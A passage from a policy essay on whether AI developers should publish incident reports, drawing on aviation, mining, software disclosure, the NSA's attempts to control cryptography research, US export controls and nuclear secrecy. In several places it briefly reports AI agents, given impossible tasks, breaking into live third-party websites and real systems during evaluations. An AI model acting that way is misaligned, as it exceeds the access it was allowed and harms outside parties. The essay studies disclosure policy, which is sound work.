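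Both organizations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get consent before testing, monitor actively during the test, and report fully afterwards. Neither account was necessary by Google's reasoning, since nobody was harmed.

Neely attributes this openness to "the certainty that the other party would publish". That is plausible, and it would explain why a developer behaves differently when only it knows about an incident. But he concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. Organizations also risk little by publishing when the worst outcome is an embarrassing log file.

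The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on publication. In August, AISI had published advice to restrict internet access and warned that near-impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking solutions. Two months later, Trajectory's agents had an impossible task and a route to someone else's live website. An impossible task may be a sensible way to test for misbehavior, but the test didn't require the open route. AISI did apply its own lessons. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and made the changes it had promised before resuming most of its work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

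### Evidence from aviation, mining and software

Other industries have argued for decades about whether to publish reports of dangerous failures, and some have measured the results. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

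The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national system for reporting near misses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over running it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA removes anything that identifies them. If someone files within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports. It publishes a large selection of the anonymized ones in a database and sends alerts about hazards.

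The aviation example therefore supports keeping confidential who made a mistake while publishing the mistake itself widely. It does not support keeping the lesson inside one company, as United did. It is hard to say how many lives the reporting system has saved. Flying became much safer, but there is no comparison group, and the FAA also required airliners to carry ground-proximity warning devices soon after the same crash. Anonymity may also work less well for AI companies than for pilots. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so removing the company's name would often hide very little.

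The evidence from mining is more rigorous and favors publicity. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator already published those records on its website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by such companies with other mines, before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. Mine operators report injuries themselves and may have underreported them, but citations, which inspectors issue, also fell.

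The records were already public, so the study measures the effect of putting them where investors would see them, not the effect of ending secrecy. This makes the result more striking in one way, because greater visibility alone was enough to change behavior. Companies also could not easily shape the records, since inspectors wrote the citations and every mine used the same categories. An AI developer that chooses which incidents to describe, and describes them in its own words, is under much weaker pressure.

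The closest comparison is software, where the evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) found that a company that had not yet fixed a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. The data were observational, but the researchers found the same pattern in a second dataset.

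Attackers also move faster when a flaw is made public. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that became public immediately and in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, although the total volume of attacks was about the same. This supports telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling the public, whereas the first study supports making it public.

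People who find a flaw in software customarily warn its maker privately. If the warning comes with a publication date, it also presses the maker to fix the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under that deadline, and the makers fixed 93 percent of them. Nobody knows how many they would have fixed without a deadline. Google faced no deadline for the Gemini break-ins, because the people who knew about them had not committed to publishing anything.

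## What happened when the US government tried to review cryptography research?

Google's Project Zero can set deadlines because it needs no one else's permission to publish. In the late 1970s, American researchers in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, nearly lost that freedom. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, wanted some control over what they published. After a warning letter, two secrecy orders and a failed attempt at legislation, it settled for letting researchers choose whether to show it their papers.

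### What the researchers had found

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key by a safe route, such as a courier. This was feasible for armies and embassies but not for a bank with thousands of distant customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two strangers could agree on a key even if someone was tapping their line. The paper also proposed giving each person a pair of related keys, one public and one private. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) compares such a pair to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner hands out the one for putting messages in and keeps the one for taking them out. The owner can also use the private key to sign messages, because nobody else has it.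 In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version of this two-key system, now called RSA.

A short example with small numbers shows how the method for agreeing on a key works. Two people openly choose the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 9, does the same and sends 6. Each then raises the number received to his or her own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get 7, the key, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw 2, 11, 8 and 6 would have to work backward to one of the secret numbers. That is easy with 11, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with a well-chosen prime number hundreds of digits long. A reader can learn the central idea from a single paragraph, which suggests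 how hard it would have been to withdraw once published.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) sets out several objections the NSA had to open cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or learn from the research that their existing codes were weak. Publication might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which stay in use for a long time. Some US equipment then in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines meant to last through 2030.

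### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's articles and was about to hold a symposium where his group would present more work. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports, which covered encryption. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate's intelligence committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

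Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that a prosecutor might disagree and the constitutional objections to a prosecution were untested. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Hellman remembered the lawyer adding that the university would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The symposium went ahead in October. Hellman presented two graduate students' work as they stood beside him on stage, because the university would have found it harder to justify paying their legal bills than his. The MIT group stopped sending out its paper while lawyers reviewed the question, then resumed, according to USACM (1994), the US policy committee of a society of computer scientists. By then, a description in *Scientific American* had brought MIT about 7,000 requests for copies.

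The NSA next intervened officially, using the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act lets a defense agency require the Patent Office to bar an inventor from disclosing an invention. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone outside the federal government. The order gave no reasons, end date or instructions for appealing.

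Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors received a secrecy order for a voice scrambler, the "phasorphone". Time magazine put the device's price at about $100 and reported that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they declined.

After protests and press coverage, the Patent Office withdrew both orders within months, Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October. Bobby Inman, the admiral who had taken over the NSA in 1977, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. Middle managers had requested the order, and nobody above them had checked the request. Inman then set up a higher-level committee to review such requests.

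The Nicolai order is the more revealing of the two because it had been through that new review. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the agency's own history of the decision. The directorates responsible for research and for protecting American communications both opposed secrecy. One official argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign communications wanted the order, and Inman sided with it, choosing to "err on the side of national security". When doubts are settled that way, one office that wants secrecy can prevail over two that know the technology and oppose it.

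Inman also thought the complaints about academic freedom were unfair. He argued that an inventor who seeks a patent wants to profit from the idea, and that the question of an order would not have arisen if Davida had simply published in a journal. This is a strange defense of a security measure, because a journal article would have been just as useful to a foreign government and would have reached it sooner.

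### Inman goes public

An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek new legislation, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He appears to have tried legislation first, with a bill modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government control nuclear information even when private citizens produce it. The NSA's historian, quoted in Stanford Magazine, called the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom.

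So Inman appealed to the researchers. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he spoke publicly about the danger. He complained that the government's legal powers in this area were "sparse" and said unrestricted publication threatened national security, though he could not explain how without revealing secrets.

Inman also listed conditions that any restriction on publishing within the United States should meet. The restriction should cover only a core of critical information likely to have a discernible effect on national security, and its rules should be as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should bear the burden of proof, a court should review its decision, and anyone who lost money should get prompt compensation. The secrecy orders of the previous year had met few of these conditions. The House Committee on Government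 Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

Inman explained the agency's motives more candidly at a congressional hearing in March 1980. He testified that none of the ideas academics had published so far was new to the government, which had usually examined them years before. His staff worried about where "some of these same bright minds" might get to in ten years' time. He added that a congressional intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication, but that he could not describe them. Davida and the historian David Kahn, who testified beside him, could not rebut evidence they were not allowed to see. In response to the suggestion that the government might restrict applications and leave theory alone, Davida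 said that someone could use the new microprocessors to turn an abstract procedure into an encrypting machine almost overnight.

Funding gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography research. In the summer of 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Inman presented this as an offer of support. But Wallerstein reports that the NSA had also told the foundation that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his work and refused its money. The foundation approved his grant in December, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided.

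### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, had meanwhile convened the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, and its first chairman had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived. None sought or received a security clearance for the work. They assumed as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed, but rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

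In 1981 the group proposed a trial of a review system that would be voluntary for both authors and journals. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any request for changes, deletions or delay. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two named by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals that took part could still ignore the result.

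Davida, the only dissenter, argued against any restraint because nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two. Wallerstein writes that both cases "were resolved to the satisfaction of all parties", which leaves open whether the authors changed anything. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. In 1994 USACM reported that some authors had decided not to publish after a request from the NSA and that others had made minor changes, but that requests had been few and had caused no lasting chilling effect. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography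 Policy* (1996) reaches the same conclusion, but cites USACM's report for it and so adds little independent support. No published total seems to exist for the later years. The accounts also disagree on when the system ended. The USACM and National Research Council reports describe it as still running, while Stanford Magazine says it lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

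Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true, but the small number of changes is hard to interpret. It could mean that the papers were harmless, or that the NSA asked for few changes because it couldn't enforce them. The agency was dissatisfied. It worried about a "blockbuster" paper, one so far ahead of the field that it would do serious damage, and disliked that journals were reading each manuscript at the same time as its own reviewers.

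The NSA had already missed one major result when it reviewed and approved the grant proposal that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to the NSA's historian, Rivest had worded the proposal so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat". Reviewing finished papers avoids this problem, but by then the author knows the result and can talk about it. Hellman thought researchers facing a ban on publication would "give 100 talks" first.

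### Two secrets that governments kept

The NSA could not suppress what outsiders discovered, but governments had more success keeping their own discoveries secret. Two of those discoveries are now public and show what happened to the knowledge.

James Ellis, a cryptographer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret key was possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a method that was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. It had made little use of the idea, which was hard to run on the computers of the early 1970s. Ellis once told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did", according to *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (Bellovin, 2011).

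Secrecy may have kept a powerful idea from Britain's adversaries for the first six years. After the idea appeared in print, another 21 years of secrecy mainly hid who had thought of it first.

The other secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and that banks used widely. IBM designed it, and the NSA advised on changes. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness, particularly in the S-boxes, the substitution tables central to the cipher. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the tables.

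In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the outputs differ. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can use the pattern to work out the key. DES was surprisingly resistant. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasoning secret because an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

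The critics had therefore been wrong about the S-boxes. The National Research Council likewise concluded that some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have made the cipher stronger against this attack. But the critics were right to be suspicious of the agency, which had also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every key took 256 times less work than it would have with 64 bits. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. Inman had publicly called the charge that the NSA weakened the standard "totally false". The agency kept its reasons for both interventions secret, so outsiders could not tell which one had strengthened the cipher.

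### A real advantage, or a delay for everyone?

The case for secrecy is strongest for differential cryptanalysis. For about 16 years the NSA knew of a general attack that most designers of foreign ciphers presumably did not. How much it learned from using the attack is still unknown. Hellman himself accepted that secret cryptography had been enormously valuable in the Second World War, when the Allies used their discoveries to protect their own messages and kept that protection from the enemy. DES users also benefited from the secret without being told it, which is better than having to choose between publishing and doing nothing.

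Users of other ciphers did not get that benefit. Soon after differential cryptanalysis became public, researchers used it to break FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced in the late 1980s. FEAL's designers could have tested for the weakness if they had known about it. A secret repair protects only the people who use the repaired product, while other designers keep building the same fault into new ones.

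Open research on public-key methods did less damage than the NSA expected. Inman later said that few buyers outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than he had feared. The low demand also weakens the claim that early publication brought quick benefits, since few people were using the encryption. The benefits came later, with mobile phones and the internet. Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives the example of criminals in the 1990s who copied other people's phone identities to make anonymous calls, until cryptographic checks stopped them. He thinks the NSA "won by losing", because its real mission was to protect the country and civilian cryptography helped do that.

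The agency seems to have moved toward the same view. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA, from the mid-1990s, went from delaying the use of cryptography to helping private companies secure their networks, even though its surveillance targets could use the same protections. Inman also changed his mind. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, and cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet design data as an example of the harm that weak security in private hands can cause.

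Bellovin's own experience is closer to an incident report than anything the NSA tried to suppress. Around 1990 he found a way to corrupt the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, so that a computer looking for one machine would reach another. Instead of publishing his paper, he shared it only with trusted colleagues and a center that coordinated responses to security problems. Attackers eventually used the method anyway, and he never learned whether the paper had leaked or somebody had rediscovered the flaw. He concluded that he had been wrong to withhold the paper and that the delay had mainly held back the development of defenses.

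On balance, this history supports publishing ideas that others are likely to find soon and that defenders can use. There is much less evidence about ideas that only a few specialists would find, such as differential cryptanalysis, because the agencies that kept them secret have never published what they gained by it.

### How far the comparison reaches

Some of this applies to reports of AI incidents. The NSA asked the public to trust its account of a danger that it could not describe, and it stood to gain from being believed because its work included reading other people's messages. An AI developer that removes a passage for security reasons asks for the same trust and also has something to gain. The DES case suggests that people will distrust even justified secrecy if the same organization has used secrecy to hide a weakness. It also shows the limits of fixing a flaw privately. OpenAI's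 warning to JFrog protected the users of JFrog's software, much as IBM's S-boxes protected the users of DES, but another company with a similar flaw would have learned nothing from the warning.

With AI incidents, though, the roles are nearly reversed. Diffie, Hellman and Davida were outsiders who wanted to publish their ideas, and the government had to persuade or compel them to stop. After an AI incident, the developer whose system did the damage holds the logs and would often prefer silence. Hellman could take his case to the newspapers because he knew everything in his paper, but someone outside OpenAI or Google who suspects an unreported incident usually has nothing to publish.

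A mathematician can also test a key-exchange method from the published paper alone, but nobody can reconstruct the events in an incident report without the transcripts. Removing a paragraph may therefore make an incident report misleading, even though a similar cut might leave a cryptography paper sound.

Diffie and Hellman discovered through reasoning what GCHQ had kept secret, and they harmed nobody. Other developers can sometimes discover a withheld lesson about agents through careful testing, but several companies learned theirs in 2026 by breaking into someone's systems. Withholding the cause of an incident therefore does more harm than withholding a theorem, at least if the cause is likely to recur elsewhere.

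Wallerstein left open whether the voluntary system would suit other fields, but noted that cryptography was unusual. At the time, it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. Few papers raised any problem, and one government agency understood the subject thoroughly. He wrote that in other fields the government would find it much harder to judge what a single paper meant for national security. Frontier AI also has few developers, but a regulator reading an incident report will generally know less about the model than the company that built it.

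Even a competent reviewer would not help when a company has decided not to publish. The NSA's system depended on a steady supply of manuscripts from people eager to publish, and its reviewers considered only whether anything should be held back. Google had decided that its Gemini break-ins did not require public disclosure, so it would have had no manuscript to send.

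## When do export controls restrict what may be published?

J. A. Meyer was right in his 1977 letter that the arms export rules covered information about encryption, and that explaining it to a foreigner could count as exporting it. Two sets of US rules still treat some information this way. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. A report about a commercial AI agent would normally fall under the EAR, if it fell under either.

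### What counts as an export

The EAR apply to "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a particular item. A control list names the items that need a license for at least some destinations. Most other items fall into a catch-all category, EAR99, and can go to most countries without a license. Information that isn't technology in this sense is generally outside the rules. An account of which servers an agent broke into would rarely help anyone build a listed item.

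Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through a conversation or by letting the person look at the material. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If one of the investigators who read transcripts at OpenAI's offices had been a foreign person, and the transcripts had contained controlled technology, OpenAI would have made a deemed export. The same rule applies when developers share controlled technology with their own foreign employees.

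Publishing the information removes nearly all of these restrictions. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online rulebook, unclassified technology leaves the scope of the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through libraries, at open conferences or on public websites qualifies. So does sending a manuscript to a journal's editors, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The two exceptions are some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay controlled even on a public website.

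### Telling one person or telling everyone

Oddly, these rules together can restrict private sharing more than publication. Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes a guide to building the attack software that an agent devised. She may need a license to email it in confidence to a researcher in Shanghai who has no part in fixing the flaw, but she doesn't need one to post it on a public website, where that researcher and any criminal can read it.

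Asking the researcher to keep the guide secret doesn't help. A company that shares a sensitive report privately will usually forbid the recipients to pass it on, and that restriction stops the report from counting as published. An outside researcher's review of a draft is easier to exempt if the company intends to publish the draft, but raw transcripts that the company means to keep private don't qualify.

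There is some logic to exempting publication but not private disclosure. A license requirement can keep information from a foreign buyer only while the information is hard to get, and the government has much less power to stop someone from addressing the public than to stop a private deal. But the distinction has little to do with how dangerous the information is. It also works against security researchers' custom of first telling the people who can fix a flaw, because it burdens private warnings.

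### What the government's own lawyers concluded

The exemption for published material owes much to doubts inside the government about whether the arms export rules were constitutional. In May 1978, ten months after Meyer's letter, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent President Carter's science adviser an opinion titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. It concluded that the licensing of cryptographic information was unconstitutional because it was a prior restraint, meaning that the government could stop speech in advance, and lacked meaningful safeguards.

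The opinion left the rules in force, and the government could still control many private transfers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) explains how its lawyers had relied on a 1978 appeals court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries*. They thought the government could require a license from a firm that helped a foreign enterprise develop sensitive technology, but not from a university lecturer, or an engineer talking with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad and use it to make arms. They allowed for special circumstances, such as "a grave and immediate threat to national security". In 1981 they had also found that proposed Commerce Department rules on technical data would be an unconstitutional prior restraint on a wide variety of speech.

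The 1984 memo also considers what would happen if one agency released another's information without permission. Once information is public, the lawyers wrote, "we cannot conceive of circumstances in which its export could be constitutionally restricted". That conclusion concerns information that is already public, so someone deciding whether to publish for the first time has to rely on the more qualified reasoning about the lecturer and the engineer.

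Research also has some protection before publication. In September 1985 President Reagan signed directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1985), the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security did require control, the government would mainly use classification.

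*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved by the directive but warned that it contained a loophole. The directive did permit restrictions under existing statutes, which include export laws, but the Commerce Department's rules now exempt information that results from fundamental research.

The definition of fundamental research fits frontier AI badly. A university experiment on agents, intended for a journal, is plainly fundamental research. OpenAI's test of an unreleased prototype looks more like proprietary development, even if a scientist would learn the same thing from both. The companies with the most to report therefore have the weakest protection before publication, although once they publish, they get the same exemption as a university.

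### Source code as speech

Computer code was harder to fit into these rules because people can read it and machines can run it. In 1994 the State Department decided that a cryptography textbook was in the public domain and needed no license. It refused to treat a diskette of source code printed in the book the same way, although someone could have made the diskette by typing in the code from the book.

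Daniel Bernstein ran into the same distinction as a graduate student at Berkeley when he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. When the government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, he challenged those too. The government replied that it was regulating what the software could do, as it would with hardware, and did not restrict scientific papers. In 1997 the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. An appeals panel agreed two to one in 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

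That opinion is no longer law, though people often cite it as establishing that code is speech. The appeals court withdrew it within months so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the panel could do so, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000 to let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government. The case went back to the trial court and ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the new rules.

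Peter Junger's case left a more durable precedent. Junger taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but would need a license to export the code electronically. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also held that courts may consider what code does, and that national security can sometimes outweigh the right to publish it. The judges did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid, because the rules had just changed.

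So neither case established a general right to publish working code. At most, they still support treating code as speech that the government may regulate more readily than prose because of what the code does. The EAR still exempt a printed book of encryption source code but control the electronic version unless it meets further conditions.

An incident report has a stronger constitutional defense than either man's software because most of it is prose about events, which is much closer to what the lecturer in the Justice Department's example might say. A report may also include code, as Hugging Face's post-mortem did. If it includes attack code, the defense might be less certain, but none is needed under the current rules, which exempt such code once it is published.

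### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The closest precedent for incident reports comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013, because they were worried about surveillance and espionage, they agreed to control systems that create, direct or deliver "intrusion software", and the technology for developing such software. Intrusion software is, roughly, software designed to evade a computer's defenses and then extract data or change how programs run.

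The second part caused most of the problems. To persuade a software company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the company is abroad, sending the explanation is an export. The researcher might therefore have had to apply for a license before sending it, which would have delayed the repair.

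The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments when it proposed adopting the control in May 2015, according to the official history in the Federal Register (2022). Many commenters objected that the text covered more than its drafters intended, that it would require licenses for transactions that improved security, and that the part on technology could cripple legitimate research. The department did not adopt its proposal, so nobody could measure the damage they predicted, and the commenters had a commercial interest in lighter regulation. But the problem they described follows from the wording, and the US government took it seriously enough to reopen an international agreement.

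Negotiations in 2016 and 2017 produced a new text, published in December 2017. It exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The US version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Both exemptions apply only if the recipient is responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair and the information is exchanged for that purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). Recipients can include a software company's developers, a network's administrators or an emergency response team. A researcher may send a foreign company details of a flaw and a working exploit even if both agree to keep them secret. The rewritten rule therefore removed the perverse incentive to publish a flaw before sharing it with these recipients.

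The exemption does not cover researchers who want to study an attack without repairing anything. In 2021, some commenters pointed out that specialists routinely exchange information unrelated to any particular repair. The bureau answered that most of this information was never controlled. Anyone may describe attackers' tactics, identify a product believed to have a flaw, or warn the owner of a network. A separate license exception also lets people send the controlled items to most countries. The main obstacles involve countries on the government's lists of concern, including China, and people acting for those countries' governments. One company complained that it would have to check a researcher's government ties before talking to him. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement.

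### Model weights, and what remains in 2026

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended US export controls to the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses, the rule imposed a worldwide license requirement on models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. It applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, so here too published weights did not need a license.

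The export control on model weights never had any practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, rescinds it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the list entry for model weights has been removed. The new restrictions concern advanced chips and access to computing power. Even the old entry would not have covered an incident report, because a description of how a model behaved does not contain its weights.

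The rules on intrusion software are therefore the most likely to matter. The bureau wrote its guidance on them before companies ran agents that could devise attacks on their own, so applying it to an agent's transcript takes some interpretation. The table shows how the rules seem to apply to the parts of a report that a developer has not published. It does not cover embargoed countries or people under sanctions.

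| Unpublished material | Sent abroad to someone repairing the flaw | Sent abroad to another researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, who was affected, which product has a flaw, what tactics the agent used | No license | No license |
| Exploit code the agent wrote | Normally no license | Normally no license |
| Instructions for developing intrusion software | Generally exempt | No license for most countries; China may need one |
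| Tools for directing or delivering intrusion software | No license, except for some governments | No license for most countries; China may need one |

Only the last two rows pose much difficulty. They correspond to the repeatable technical detail and parts of the raw transcripts. A long transcript might contain both kinds of material scattered through millions of words, and someone would have to find it all before sending the transcript to a researcher in China, which is a real but narrow burden on international research.

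Export rules would not have justified the delays of 2026 either. OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the vulnerability in the agency's server on the day OpenAI documented the breach. Anthropic could have warned Britain's AISI that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, because such a warning contains no controlled technology.

No current US export control appears to stop a developer from publishing an ordinary report of agent behavior, including its technical details. Unusual exceptions would be a report containing classified information, or one about an agent built for military hacking, which could fall under the stricter arms rules. Developers outside the US also have to consider their own governments' rules. In 2012, the Dutch government required a virologist to get an export license before sending one of the H5N1 bird flu papers to a journal.

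## Can information be secret from the moment it is created?

Export rules mostly exempt published information, but US law is much stricter about nuclear weapons. Some information about them is legally secret from its creation, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. This rule is usually called "born secret". It dates from 1946, but physicists had voluntarily begun keeping nuclear secrets several years earlier.

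### The physicists' agreement

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus (fission). If each split released enough new neutrons to cause more than one further split, the reaction would multiply and might release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was now in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about it. When he suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!", as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi thought it was cautious to play down a chain reaction because it would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that it would.

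By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision to ask the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Authors would still submit their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay publication, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

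The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. The group had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The US government's official account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a single American letter that had already appeared. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would honor such a pact, and feared losing research money if rivals published first. As far as he knew, only two refugees with little standing at Columbia were behind the proposal. After the French estimate appeared, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

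The US government left decisions about secrecy to the scientists. In April 1940 an admiral told them they could censor themselves if they thought it necessary. That June, as German troops overran France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. A committee of physicists approved the harmless ones and withheld the rest, intending to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

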